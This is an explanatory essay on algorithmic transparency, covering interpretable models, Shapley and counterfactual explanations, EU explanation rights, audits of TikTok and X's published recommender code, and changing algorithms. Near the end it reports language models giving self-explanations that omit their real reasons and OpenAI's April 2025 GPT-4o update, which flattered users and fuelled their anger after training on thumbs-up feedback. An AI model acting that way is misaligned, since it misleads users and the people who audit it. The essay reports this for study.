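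London discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London argues that the network was right about patients' risk of death under the care they usually received, but that it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needed intensive care. He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks on which trials have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

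But the asthma case also shows why it helps to be able to read a model. The network could have passed a test of accuracy on the hospitals' records, since those records contained the same pattern. Someone had to notice how it treated asthma to realise that it was unsuitable for allocating care. A trial in which the network allocated care might also have revealed the problem, but only after some asthmatics had gone without treatment they needed. Rudin gives a similar example of a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine, not the patient's illness. If a hospital bought new machines, the network could be much less accurate than it was in tests. London would address this by testing each model on data from varied settings and continuing to check it after doctors start using it.

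In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that favouring interpretability is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that an accurate tool helps nobody if clinicians refuse to use it. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

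### Are people any easier to understand?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how well people explain themselves. A sentencing judge can list the factors she considered and say how much weight she gave them, but nobody can observe how she arrived at those weights. People often invent reasons afterwards and sincerely believe them. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity influences judges about as much as jurors. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

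Zerilli and colleagues criticise a House of Lords committee that wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for them. The committee accepted that this might mean delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues argue that such a rule would exclude the best tools from the fields that could gain most from them, while people in the same jobs could go on giving much less complete explanations. They would base the standard on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. Parole decisions and medical screening would need regular performance checks, while recommender systems might need only a certificate in advance. The DSA has since set a stricter standard for the largest platforms by making audits compulsory.

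In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend holding algorithms to a higher standard than people in certain situations. Algorithms can also be examined more thoroughly than people, which is a practical reason to ask more of them. An investigator can give a model the same defendant's case a thousand times and change one fact each time, but nobody can do this with a judge.

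Scale seems to be another reason, since a prejudiced model affects every applicant to the bank, not just those at one branch, as a prejudiced loan officer would. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that wider reach only makes decisions more consequential. They thereby concede much of what their critics want, because organisations often buy algorithms precisely to make decisions about large numbers of people.

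### What the law could require

Kroll's argument supports requiring operators to document a system's purpose, the assumptions behind it, the alternatives they considered and their grounds for thinking the system adequate. Operators could still use an opaque model. Like Bovens, Kroll warns that records do not produce accountability by themselves.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. A regulator enforcing the ban would have to define "equally well". Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a margin of 0.005 before they ran their tests. With that margin, the ban would have excluded the opaque models from heart screening but allowed the black box that scored 0.917 when the interpretable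 model scored 0.900.

A company could also evade the ban by not looking very hard for an alternative. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods across 216 datasets. No method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, so a company could try one unsuitable method and report that interpretable models had failed. A regulator could specify several methods that companies must try, though those designed to produce the most compact models took much longer to train.

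The House of Lords committee went further than Rudin. It wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in safety-critical uses, even if it was less accurate. Alex John London would have regulators demand proof of performance instead, including trials comparing the systems with current medical practice. Zerilli and colleagues would add that a person doing the same job with the same stakes should face an equally demanding standard.

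A bank could satisfy most of these demands by documenting its reasons, trying an EBM and proving that its final choice works. General-purpose models are harder to regulate this way. Rudin's ban would not affect them, because no interpretable model does the same job, and London's approach requires a defined use. Regulators would have to assess each important use separately, such as the hospital's note-summariser and the bank's complaints assistant, or judge the developer's decision to release the model.

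## Can explaining single decisions replace understanding the system?

A bank that tries simpler models and decides to keep its opaque network still has to give rejected applicants some reason. It can give them a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision without simplifying the network or requiring anyone to work out what algorithm it has learned. Some of these methods estimate how much each fact about an applicant moved her score, and others look for a change that would have got her the loan.

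### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for a result. Under the three-factor lending formula, for example, an applicant with eight years of on-time payments, 45 per cent credit use and two recent applications scored 560 and needed 620. The bank can compare her with a successful borrower who has ten years of on-time payments, 20 per cent credit use and one recent application. He scores 600 + 100 − 40 − 15 = 645. Of the 85 points between them, 20 come from payment history, 50 from credit use and 15 from the extra application, so the bank writes to her that the main reason was her credit use. US lenders already send letters like this, usually naming no more than four reasons. Federal rules do not let them say only that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

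The shares depend on whom the bank picks for the comparison. Another successful borrower has 18 years of payments, uses 40 per cent of his limit and has also applied twice, which gives him a score of 670. Compared with him, the applicant loses 100 of the 110 missing points to payment history and only 10 to credit use, so the main reason changes even though the applicant and the formula are the same.

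A neural network's score is harder to divide among its inputs, because the effect of one input depends on the others. In the two-unit network described earlier, the score is the years of payments plus the credit use (in tens of per cent), plus three times any amount by which the years exceed the credit use. An applicant with three years of payments who uses 50 per cent of his limit scores 8, and a borrower with eight years who uses 20 per cent scores 28.

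To divide the 20-point gap, a program can start with the successful borrower and swap in the applicant's facts one at a time. If it swaps payment history first, the score drops from 28 to 8, and swapping credit use then makes no difference. If it swaps credit use first, the score drops to 22, and payment history accounts for the other 14 points. A popular solution is to average each fact's effect over every possible order, which attributes 17 points to payment history and 3 to credit use. These averages are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised them for sharing a team's winnings among its members. With 300 inputs there are far too many orders to try, so programs usually estimate the average.

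Other methods fit a simple formula to the network's behaviour near the applicant's case. At 60 per cent credit use he would score 9, and at 40 per cent he would score 7. The fitted formula therefore shows that borrowing raises his score, while the Shapley method shows that it lowers the score. Both calculations are right, but they measure different things. If he read only the Shapley result and paid off a fifth of his debt, his score would fall.

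Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, found that formulas fitted to a single applicant can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even in simple cases. Such a formula may also be arbitrarily wrong about applicants unlike that one. Wachter and her colleagues knew of no research on how to make these limitations clear to lay people.

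### The smallest change that would have altered the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose giving people a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change in the facts that would have produced the result they wanted. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him he would have got it with an income of £45,000. He doesn't need to know anything about the model. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change before applying again.

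One refusal can have many correct counterfactuals. The applicant who scored 560 could have reached 620 in any of these ways:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Credit use of 15 per cent instead of 45 | 600 + 80 − 30 − 30 = 620 |
| 14 years of on-time payments instead of 8 | 600 + 140 − 90 − 30 = 620 |
| Credit use of 30 per cent and no recent applications | 600 + 80 − 60 − 0 = 620 |
| 10 years of payments and credit use of 25 per cent | 600 + 100 − 50 − 30 = 620 |

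All four are true, but not equally useful. She may be able to act on a letter about her debt this year by paying some of it off, whereas a letter about her payment history tells her to come back in six years. The bank chooses which one to send, and it could choose badly or in its own interest. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

A computer can find them without anyone understanding the model. It searches for alternative facts x′ that minimise

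λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the score the applicant wanted, x is her actual facts and d measures how far the alternative is from them. The program raises λ, the penalty for missing the desired score, until the result is close enough.

Someone has to choose the measure of distance, and that choice can determine the advice. If the program counts units, waiting six years is a change of 6 and cutting credit use by 30 percentage points is a change of 30, so it advises her to wait. If it instead divides each change by how much applicants typically differ, say 3 years and 20 percentage points, waiting counts as 2 and cutting credit use as 1.5, so it advises her to pay off debt.

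Wachter and colleagues met the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. They asked what changes would bring one student's prediction up to the average. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the program changed the student's race to −0.65. When they allowed only 0 and 1, it raised the student's earlier grade average from 3.3 to 4.4. When they adjusted for how widely each quantity varied, it kept the grades the same and raised the exam score from 30.5 to 33.0.

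The method also treats the facts as independent of each other. Suppose the applicant opens a second credit card with the same limit as her first. Her credit use halves to 22.5 per cent, which adds 45 points to her score, but the new application takes off 15, so she reaches only 590. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification, partly because they want people to be able to check their data for errors, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. They are more cautious about images, because the same kind of search can find barely visible changes to a photograph that make a classifier label it as something else, and such changes explain very little.

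### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman thought the GDPR created a right to an explanation, but Wachter and colleagues disagreed because it mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not legally binding.

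The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the right to an explanation exists. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

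A court in Vienna had to decide what else the agency must disclose to CK. The court's expert wanted the agency to hand over the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same method over about a year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

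The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank that explained a decision only by sending the applicant all 2.3 million parameters of its lending network would therefore break the law, even though it had disclosed the whole model. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the system is. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The court added that the judges in Vienna might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues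 proposed.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This also matters for accuracy, because CK could not tell whether even a clear explanation was true, but a regulator with the formula could check it.

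The right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. It may therefore not apply when a bank's staff genuinely make the final decision. France closed this gap for its public bodies in 2016. When an algorithm contributes to an administrative decision, even if it only assists an official, the citizen can ask what data it used and how it weighted them in her case.

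Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. It lets someone seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where no other EU law provides such a right.

When people can start using Article 86 is less clear. The Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026 when lawmakers amended the Act that year, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI*. However, the amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*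 (2026). Because Article 86 depends on that classification, a rejected borrower can be sure of using it only from December 2027, although she could argue for the earlier date.

### Explanations that do not match the decision

Like CK, TikTok users may receive explanations that contradict the facts. When viewers ask why TikTok recommended a video, it gives reasons such as "This video is popular in your country". Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested these reasons with automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled, so they could compare the reasons with what each account had actually done. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. Many other reasons were also incompatible with the accounts' behaviour, and some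 generic ones appeared in every explanation.

The 34 per cent figure may not describe TikTok today. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, 2025) found that such studies are hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly. In its tests, the feeds of accounts that behaved identically overlapped by only about 10 per cent, so another account might have received the false reason more or less often. But chance variation in the feed cannot explain why the reason was false, because this account had not commented, whichever videos it was shown.

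False explanations can also mislead the people who check on a platform. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of large platforms under the Digital Services Act and warned of circularity. An auditor who relies on a platform's explanations to judge whether it complies with the law may be using inaccurate information from the system being audited.

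A language model can write its own explanation, which makes the problem harder to notice. If a loan officer asks a chatbot why it advised against a loan, it will usually give a fluent reason. But it generates that reason in the same way as any other text, so the reason may have had little to do with the advice. The bank could test this by submitting the same application many times, changing only the applicant's name. If the advice changed with the name but the chatbot always cited income, its explanations would be omitting the name's effect.

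Models sometimes leave relevant information out of what they write, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with Claude. Their finding counts against accepting a chatbot's stated reasons for a lending decision without testing them, though it does not show how often those reasons would be wrong in ordinary lending.

### Whether seeing a model helps people catch its mistakes

An accurate explanation may still not improve anyone's judgement. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants could see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about each flat or eight. They designed both versions to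 predict the same price for nearly every flat, so that differences in people's behaviour would come from the model's presentation.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it at least in that sense. But for ordinary flats, they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people given an eight-fact model whose workings were hidden, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

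The last flat the researchers showed participants was unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at $1.5 million, which was much too high. People who could see the model's formula gave estimates closer to this value than people who could not. Those who saw the two-fact formula estimated $1.48 million on average. To check whether New York's high prices had confused people, the researchers divided the prices by ten and recruited 750 new participants, and the result was much the same.

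Seeing the formula did not make people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes when they estimated each price before seeing the model, as in the third experiment, or when a message pointed out that a flat was unusual, as in the fourth. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula had given people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange layout. In the earlier experiments, people had also guessed the model's prediction first, and they may have stuck too closely to that guess.

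These participants were lay people recruited online and paid a few dollars at most. Loan officers might do better, but expertise doesn't guarantee it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, one of which calculates attributions from Shapley values. The people pricing flats also had an advantage over anyone reading a post-hoc explanation, because they saw the model's real formula rather than an approximation.

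The experiments do suggest some simple improvements that would not reveal anything more about the model. A bank could ask its loan officers to assess each application before they see the model's assessment, and it could flag applications that look unlike the ones in the model's training data.

### Harms that no single explanation shows

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy, because people harmed by an automated decision generally want it corrected, and an explanation does not do that. They also argue that rights people exercise individually are badly suited to harms that fall on groups.

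The lending formula shows how explanations can fail to reveal such a harm. Suppose card companies have tended to give women lower limits than men with similar finances. A woman and a man each owe £900, have eight years of on-time payments and have made two recent applications. Her credit limit is £2,000, so she uses 45 per cent of it, scores 560 and is refused the loan. His limit is £6,000, so he uses 15 per cent, scores 620 and gets it. The bank correctly tells her that she would have got the loan with credit use of 15 per cent. It could send an equally correct letter to every other woman it refuses without mentioning sex in any of them. Someone would have to compare the results for women and men to see the pattern.

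Wachter and colleagues agree with much of this, although they favour explanations. They doubt that any explanation of an individual decision can help enforce fairness, and expect large-scale statistical analysis to work best for finding systematic bias. They also cite research in which models that relied mainly on factors people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racist. A reader could therefore approve of every factor in an explanation even though the model discriminates.

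But statistics about groups do not help someone whose own file is wrong. The bank might approve men and women at the same rate while refusing one woman because her file contains another person's debts. If it tells her that she would have qualified by using 15 per cent of her available credit, and her statement shows that she was, she knows what to challenge. Under the GDPR, she can also ask for a person to review a fully automated decision. The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons.

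Exercising the right can take a long time. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. The Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025 and left the court in Vienna to apply it. The dispute was over a phone contract worth €10 a month. Few people would go to such trouble, and most of those who gave up would never learn whether their explanation was accurate.

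Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) raise a similar concern about public services in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*. They find that most work on explaining AI is too technical for lay people, covers only the inside of the model, and gives people no way to change anything. They consider transparency meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and supports action. A counterfactual explanation of a loan decision can meet that standard if the applicant can pay off her debt or correct the bank's records. TikTok's reasons would meet it less easily, even if they were all true, since a viewer who learns that she saw a clip because she liked similar ones has no refusal to appeal.

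Edwards and Veale suggest that auditors could examine a system's inputs and outputs without looking inside it. With the bank's records, an auditor could find the gap between women's and men's approval rates even if no applicant had asked for an explanation.

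## What does publishing the source code show?

Besides explaining single decisions, an operator could publish the program that makes them. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have done this for any part of its recommender system, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). When X first released code for its "For You" feed in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X has since published several more versions, so outsiders have had a chance to test that promise.

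### How a post reaches the feed

X (2026) describes the process in the notes to its May release. When someone opens the feed, the program gathers candidate posts by taking recent ones from the accounts she follows and searching the rest of X for posts by strangers. For that search, one neural network turns her past activity into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the program picks the posts whose lists best match hers. It then removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked.

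Another model predicts how likely she is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The program combines the predictions into one score:

score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability)

Actions that suggest a user dislikes a post have negative weights. The program lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and selects the posts with the highest scores. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

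As with the video app's clips, the weights can decide which post comes first. Suppose the model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and gives post B chances of 0.04 and 0.03. If both actions have a weight of 1, A wins by 0.11 to 0.07. If the weight of a reply rises to 10, B wins by 0.34 to 0.20. A wins whenever that weight is below 3 and B wins whenever it is above 3, so a reader can't tell from the formula alone which post X favours.

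### From written rules to one model

The 2023 system already used machine learning. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the program gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, a simple statistical model narrowed them down, and a neural network scored those that were left. But engineers decided what the models would take into account. They wrote hundreds of features, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. A feature is a fact that a program works out and passes to a model, such as a post's topic or its author's reputation. Engineers also wrote some preferences directly into the code, including one that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts.

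In January 2026 X published a new system built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted the transformer from the language model Grok-1. The company says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The transformer learns to predict what a user will do next from a record of what she has liked, shared and replied to.

The new code is simpler to follow, but it shows a reader less about what X favours. In the old system, a reader could find the subscriber bonus in the line that applied it. If the transformer has learned to favour some kind of account, that preference is spread across its parameters and does not appear in any line of code. Some written rules remain outside the model. One multiplies the scores of posts by strangers by 0.75, and another moves new posts by little-known authors up towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place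 in the feed.

### Weights and models in each release

To reproduce X's ranking, an outsider would need both the ranking weights and the trained prediction model. No release is known to have included both as X uses them.

| Release | Ranking weights | Prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published separately from the code | Training code, no trained model |
| September 2025 | Zeros in place of the live values | Not included |
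| January 2026 | Not included | Design, no trained model |
| May 2026 | Formula without values | Small trained model |
| August 2026 | Published | Training code, artificial data and small versions |

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who analysed the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that Twitter kept the weights separate from the code because engineers adjust them often. The published weights counted one reply as much as 27 likes. Twitter withheld the trained models because they could expose users' private behaviour, and it withheld most of the code for detecting rule-breaking posts because people might use it to avoid detection.

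The January 2026 release had no model weights. PPC Land points out that it also lacked the advertising code Musk had promised ten days earlier. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and that nobody could really use it for an audit. In May, X added some advertising code and a two-layer model that anyone could download and run. Readers could now watch the whole process run, though the small model may not rank posts the way the full one does.

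X published its working weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting it. A reply was therefore worth ten likes, as in the second version of the example above. People soon worked out that one report would cancel 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note saying this was wrong, because the program multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and does not count the likes and reports a post has received. They also said that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

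Even a reader who interprets the weights correctly needs the model's predictions to work out how posts rank. With the August weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17. If the model also predicted a 0.0004 chance of B being reported, B would lose 0.094 and drop behind A. Only the trained model can produce that probability. X released training code in August, with artificial data to try it on, but a model trained on that data would not learn how X's users behave. Narayanan considers data much more important than code here, because two models trained on the same data by different methods generally behave more alike than two trained by the same method on different data.

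### Following the code upstream

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) measured how much an outsider can establish from a release of this kind. The September 2025 version they examined has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they began with the code that assembles the finished feed and worked backwards. They checked that the feed still used each component, then traced the information it relied on until they found the source or reached something X had not released, which they called a dead end. They also graded the components by how much of each an outsider can see. For some, both the logic and the numbers are visible, and for others only the logic. Some appear only as a request to a hidden service, and a few only as a name.

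The example used to illustrate the method is a reply by a paying subscriber that X might show to someone who does not follow him. X's program drops posts older than 48 hours, and anyone can read that rule in full. A model on another server then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, but outsiders cannot see how. The program multiplies the resulting score by 0.75 because the reader does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56.25 per cent of the original score. X can change both multipliers in the live system without changing the published code.

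Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in code that the feed uses:

- Four concern scoring. X withheld two ranking models, the service that measures how well a post fits a user's interests, and the settings behind its reputation score for accounts.
- Three concern Grok, the language model that X now uses to label posts. X withheld the prompts and model that produce the labels, the definitions of the labels, and the key to its numbered topics.
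- Four concern lists and products that X maintains elsewhere. These are a table of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances of distribution, an index of evergreen videos, the source of the verification marks other than the blue one, and the entire product behind a row of videos in the feed.
- The last two are the live values of 30 ranking weights, and the switches that determine which parts of the system run at all.

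The published code leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know. An auditor can see that Grok labels some posts as spam or low quality, but not what criteria it uses or how often it is wrong. The September 2025 code shows which actions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards.

When X moved from rules to models, people outside the company lost the ability to measure how much the blue tick, which users can buy, affects ranking. In March 2023 the code multiplied subscribers' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found no such multiplier in use in the 2025 version. Instead, the ranking model receives the author's subscriber status as an input, which may raise the score, lower it or have no effect.

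Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings that the release does not define, all in code from 2023 that the feed no longer uses. Some of these settings were for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses. A journalist who found those filters might reasonably report that X was hiding its rivals' posts. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made false findings of this kind themselves if they had not checked which code was still in use.

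They ask X for four things: the live values of its settings, a list of the code in use, releases that keep pace with the live system, and documentation of Grok's prompts, training aims and error rates. Even this would not be enough for Grok, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. Auditors would also need the labels it originally gave. To find out which mechanisms are active and how they affect people's feeds, auditors would have to combine the code with logs and tests of the running service.

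X's August 2026 release met part of the first request, but for a newer system than the one they studied. Other switches apparently remain hidden. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows each release, describes a new rule under which posts that fish for replies earn no points for those replies. He could not confirm that the rule was active, because the final switch was not in the public code.

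### Open code that nobody reads

The Heartbleed bug is the standard counterexample to a common argument for open-source software, that if enough people can read a program, someone will notice its faults. The bug was in OpenSSL, an open-source program that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. One of its features let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. The code did not verify the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and anyone could read its code, but the public did not learn of the bug until April 2014.

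Publishing the code did help in the end, because outside specialists found the bug and anyone could inspect the repair. But those specialists had the skill and a reason to look, and publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will have either. Academic auditors had rarely examined platforms' code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, of which one examined source code and none examined the code of a recommender system, although X's had been public since 2023.

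Reading code now takes much less work. Bekavac and Mayer used Claude models to find definitions and trace references across X's files, and checked the results themselves. Mick also reads each release with Claude. The objection that too few people will read published code may therefore become weaker, but readers still cannot find a model or a setting that X left out.

### What outsiders learned

The releases did reveal things that X had not made plain. Twitter had advertised that it gave priority to subscribers' replies, but Narayanan learned from the code that it boosted their ordinary posts too. He could not say how much this increased their audience. Doubling a post's score does not double its readers, because the effect depends on competing posts and how people respond.

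Narayanan learned more from the 2023 weights. "Not interested" counted heavily against a post, so users could improve their feeds by pressing it. The formula also ignored how long people paused over a post, which he welcomed because people often stare at things they would never choose to share. But X's notes of May 2026 list pausing among the predicted actions. Outsiders would have struggled to notice this change without the two releases.

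Other researchers have used the code to investigate particular harms. Amnesty International (2025) used it to assess X's role in the racist riots in Britain in 2024, which followed false claims that a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker had carried out an attack. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* used it to reconstruct the 2023 system and study how false posts spread, then ran the reconstruction with the 2026 weights. Such a study can show what a system of this design tends to do, but the live feed might behave differently.

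Bekavac and Mayer's most useful results are specific questions to put to X. They found, for instance, that Grok can label a post as left-wing, right-wing or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and they found nothing in the release to contradict this. However, the program can record how many posts of each kind it showed to a particular user. Outsiders cannot tell whether X has switched this on or who uses the records, but a researcher with rights under the Digital Services Act could ask X for this information. Thickstun is right that nobody could complete an audit from the code, but an auditor can use it to work out what information to demand.

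X has been less open with its data than with its code. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including one over researchers' access to data. Narayanan had complained in 2023 that, at about the time Twitter published the code, it dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and nearly ended research through its data service.

Musk has not kept his original promise, because an outsider without the trained model and a user's history cannot work out what X will probably show that user. Without an independent check, outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk said he would publish all of X's code and invite independent reviewers to compare it with the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

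## What can be disclosed about an algorithm that keeps changing?

If independent reviewers confirmed that X was running exactly the code it had published, their finding would hold only until X's engineers next changed something. Ananny and Crawford argue more generally that even an algorithm's source code, training data and test data together would give outsiders only a snapshot. The problem is worst with systems that learn as they run, and with platforms whose settings, features and user numbers keep changing. Someone who studies only the current version also misses the earlier ones and the operator's reasons for replacing them.

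A snapshot of the algorithm is sometimes enough. CK, the Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract, wanted to know how the credit agency had scored her on one occasion. She could have learned that from the formula in use that day, however often the agency changed it later. But a borrower who plans to reapply next year needs to know what the bank will do then, and an old snapshot may mislead her.

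### How algorithms change

A bank might retrain its lending model every quarter on recent loans. The code stays the same, but the parameters, the error rates and the advice to applicants change. Under the three-factor formula, one applicant scored 560 and learned that she would reach the required 620 if she cut her credit use from 45 to 15 per cent. If the next retraining raises the deduction for each percentage point from 2 to 2.5, and she follows the advice while nothing else about her changes, she scores 600 + 80 − 37.5 − 30 = 612.5. The bank turns her down again, although the advice in its letter was correct when she received it. It could avoid this by promising to honour the advice in its letters for a year.

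Other systems learn continuously. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine that swaps two links when users click the second more often. Any published copy of such a system's rule is out of date as soon as it appears. Outsiders could not reproduce the system from its code and data either, because its state also depends on when users interact with it. A description of how the system learns would stay accurate for longer.

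Companies also run several versions at once. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares their results with those of users on the current one. If the video app gives replies a weight of 10 for some viewers and 2 for the rest, clip B plays first for the first group and clip A for the second. Any single published weight is then wrong for some viewers as soon as it appears. Ten independent tests with two versions each can produce 1,024 combinations, and an accurate disclosure would have to tell each viewer which one she has.

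Operators can change a system's behaviour without retraining it or editing its code. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that uses a vendor's software to screen job applicants. The retailer's staff use the vendor's control panel to change how the tool weighs applicants' scores and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. A published description of the underlying model would still be accurate after these changes, but any published score weights, cut-offs and selection rates would be out of date.

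A supplier can also change a product that a customer is already using. In another of CERRE's examples, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the hiring tool with a newer one, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The retailer's settings stay the same, but its test results describe the earlier version. The retailer cannot tell applicants about the change unless the vendor discloses it.

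The vaguest disclosures stay accurate longest as an algorithm changes. "We recommend clips similar to ones you have enjoyed" could remain true through a hundred retrainings because it reveals so little about how the algorithm works. The descriptions of "main parameters" that the DSA requires in platforms' terms and conditions also stay accurate longer but reveal little.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

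OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A daily ChatGPT user could have encountered the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again that week, all under the name GPT-4o.

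OpenAI trains its models to produce responses that score well on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Its first explanation, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Outsiders cannot check either explanation without access to the training process.

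The people with the most access to the model did not foresee the problem. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the new version on the basis of the favourable results.

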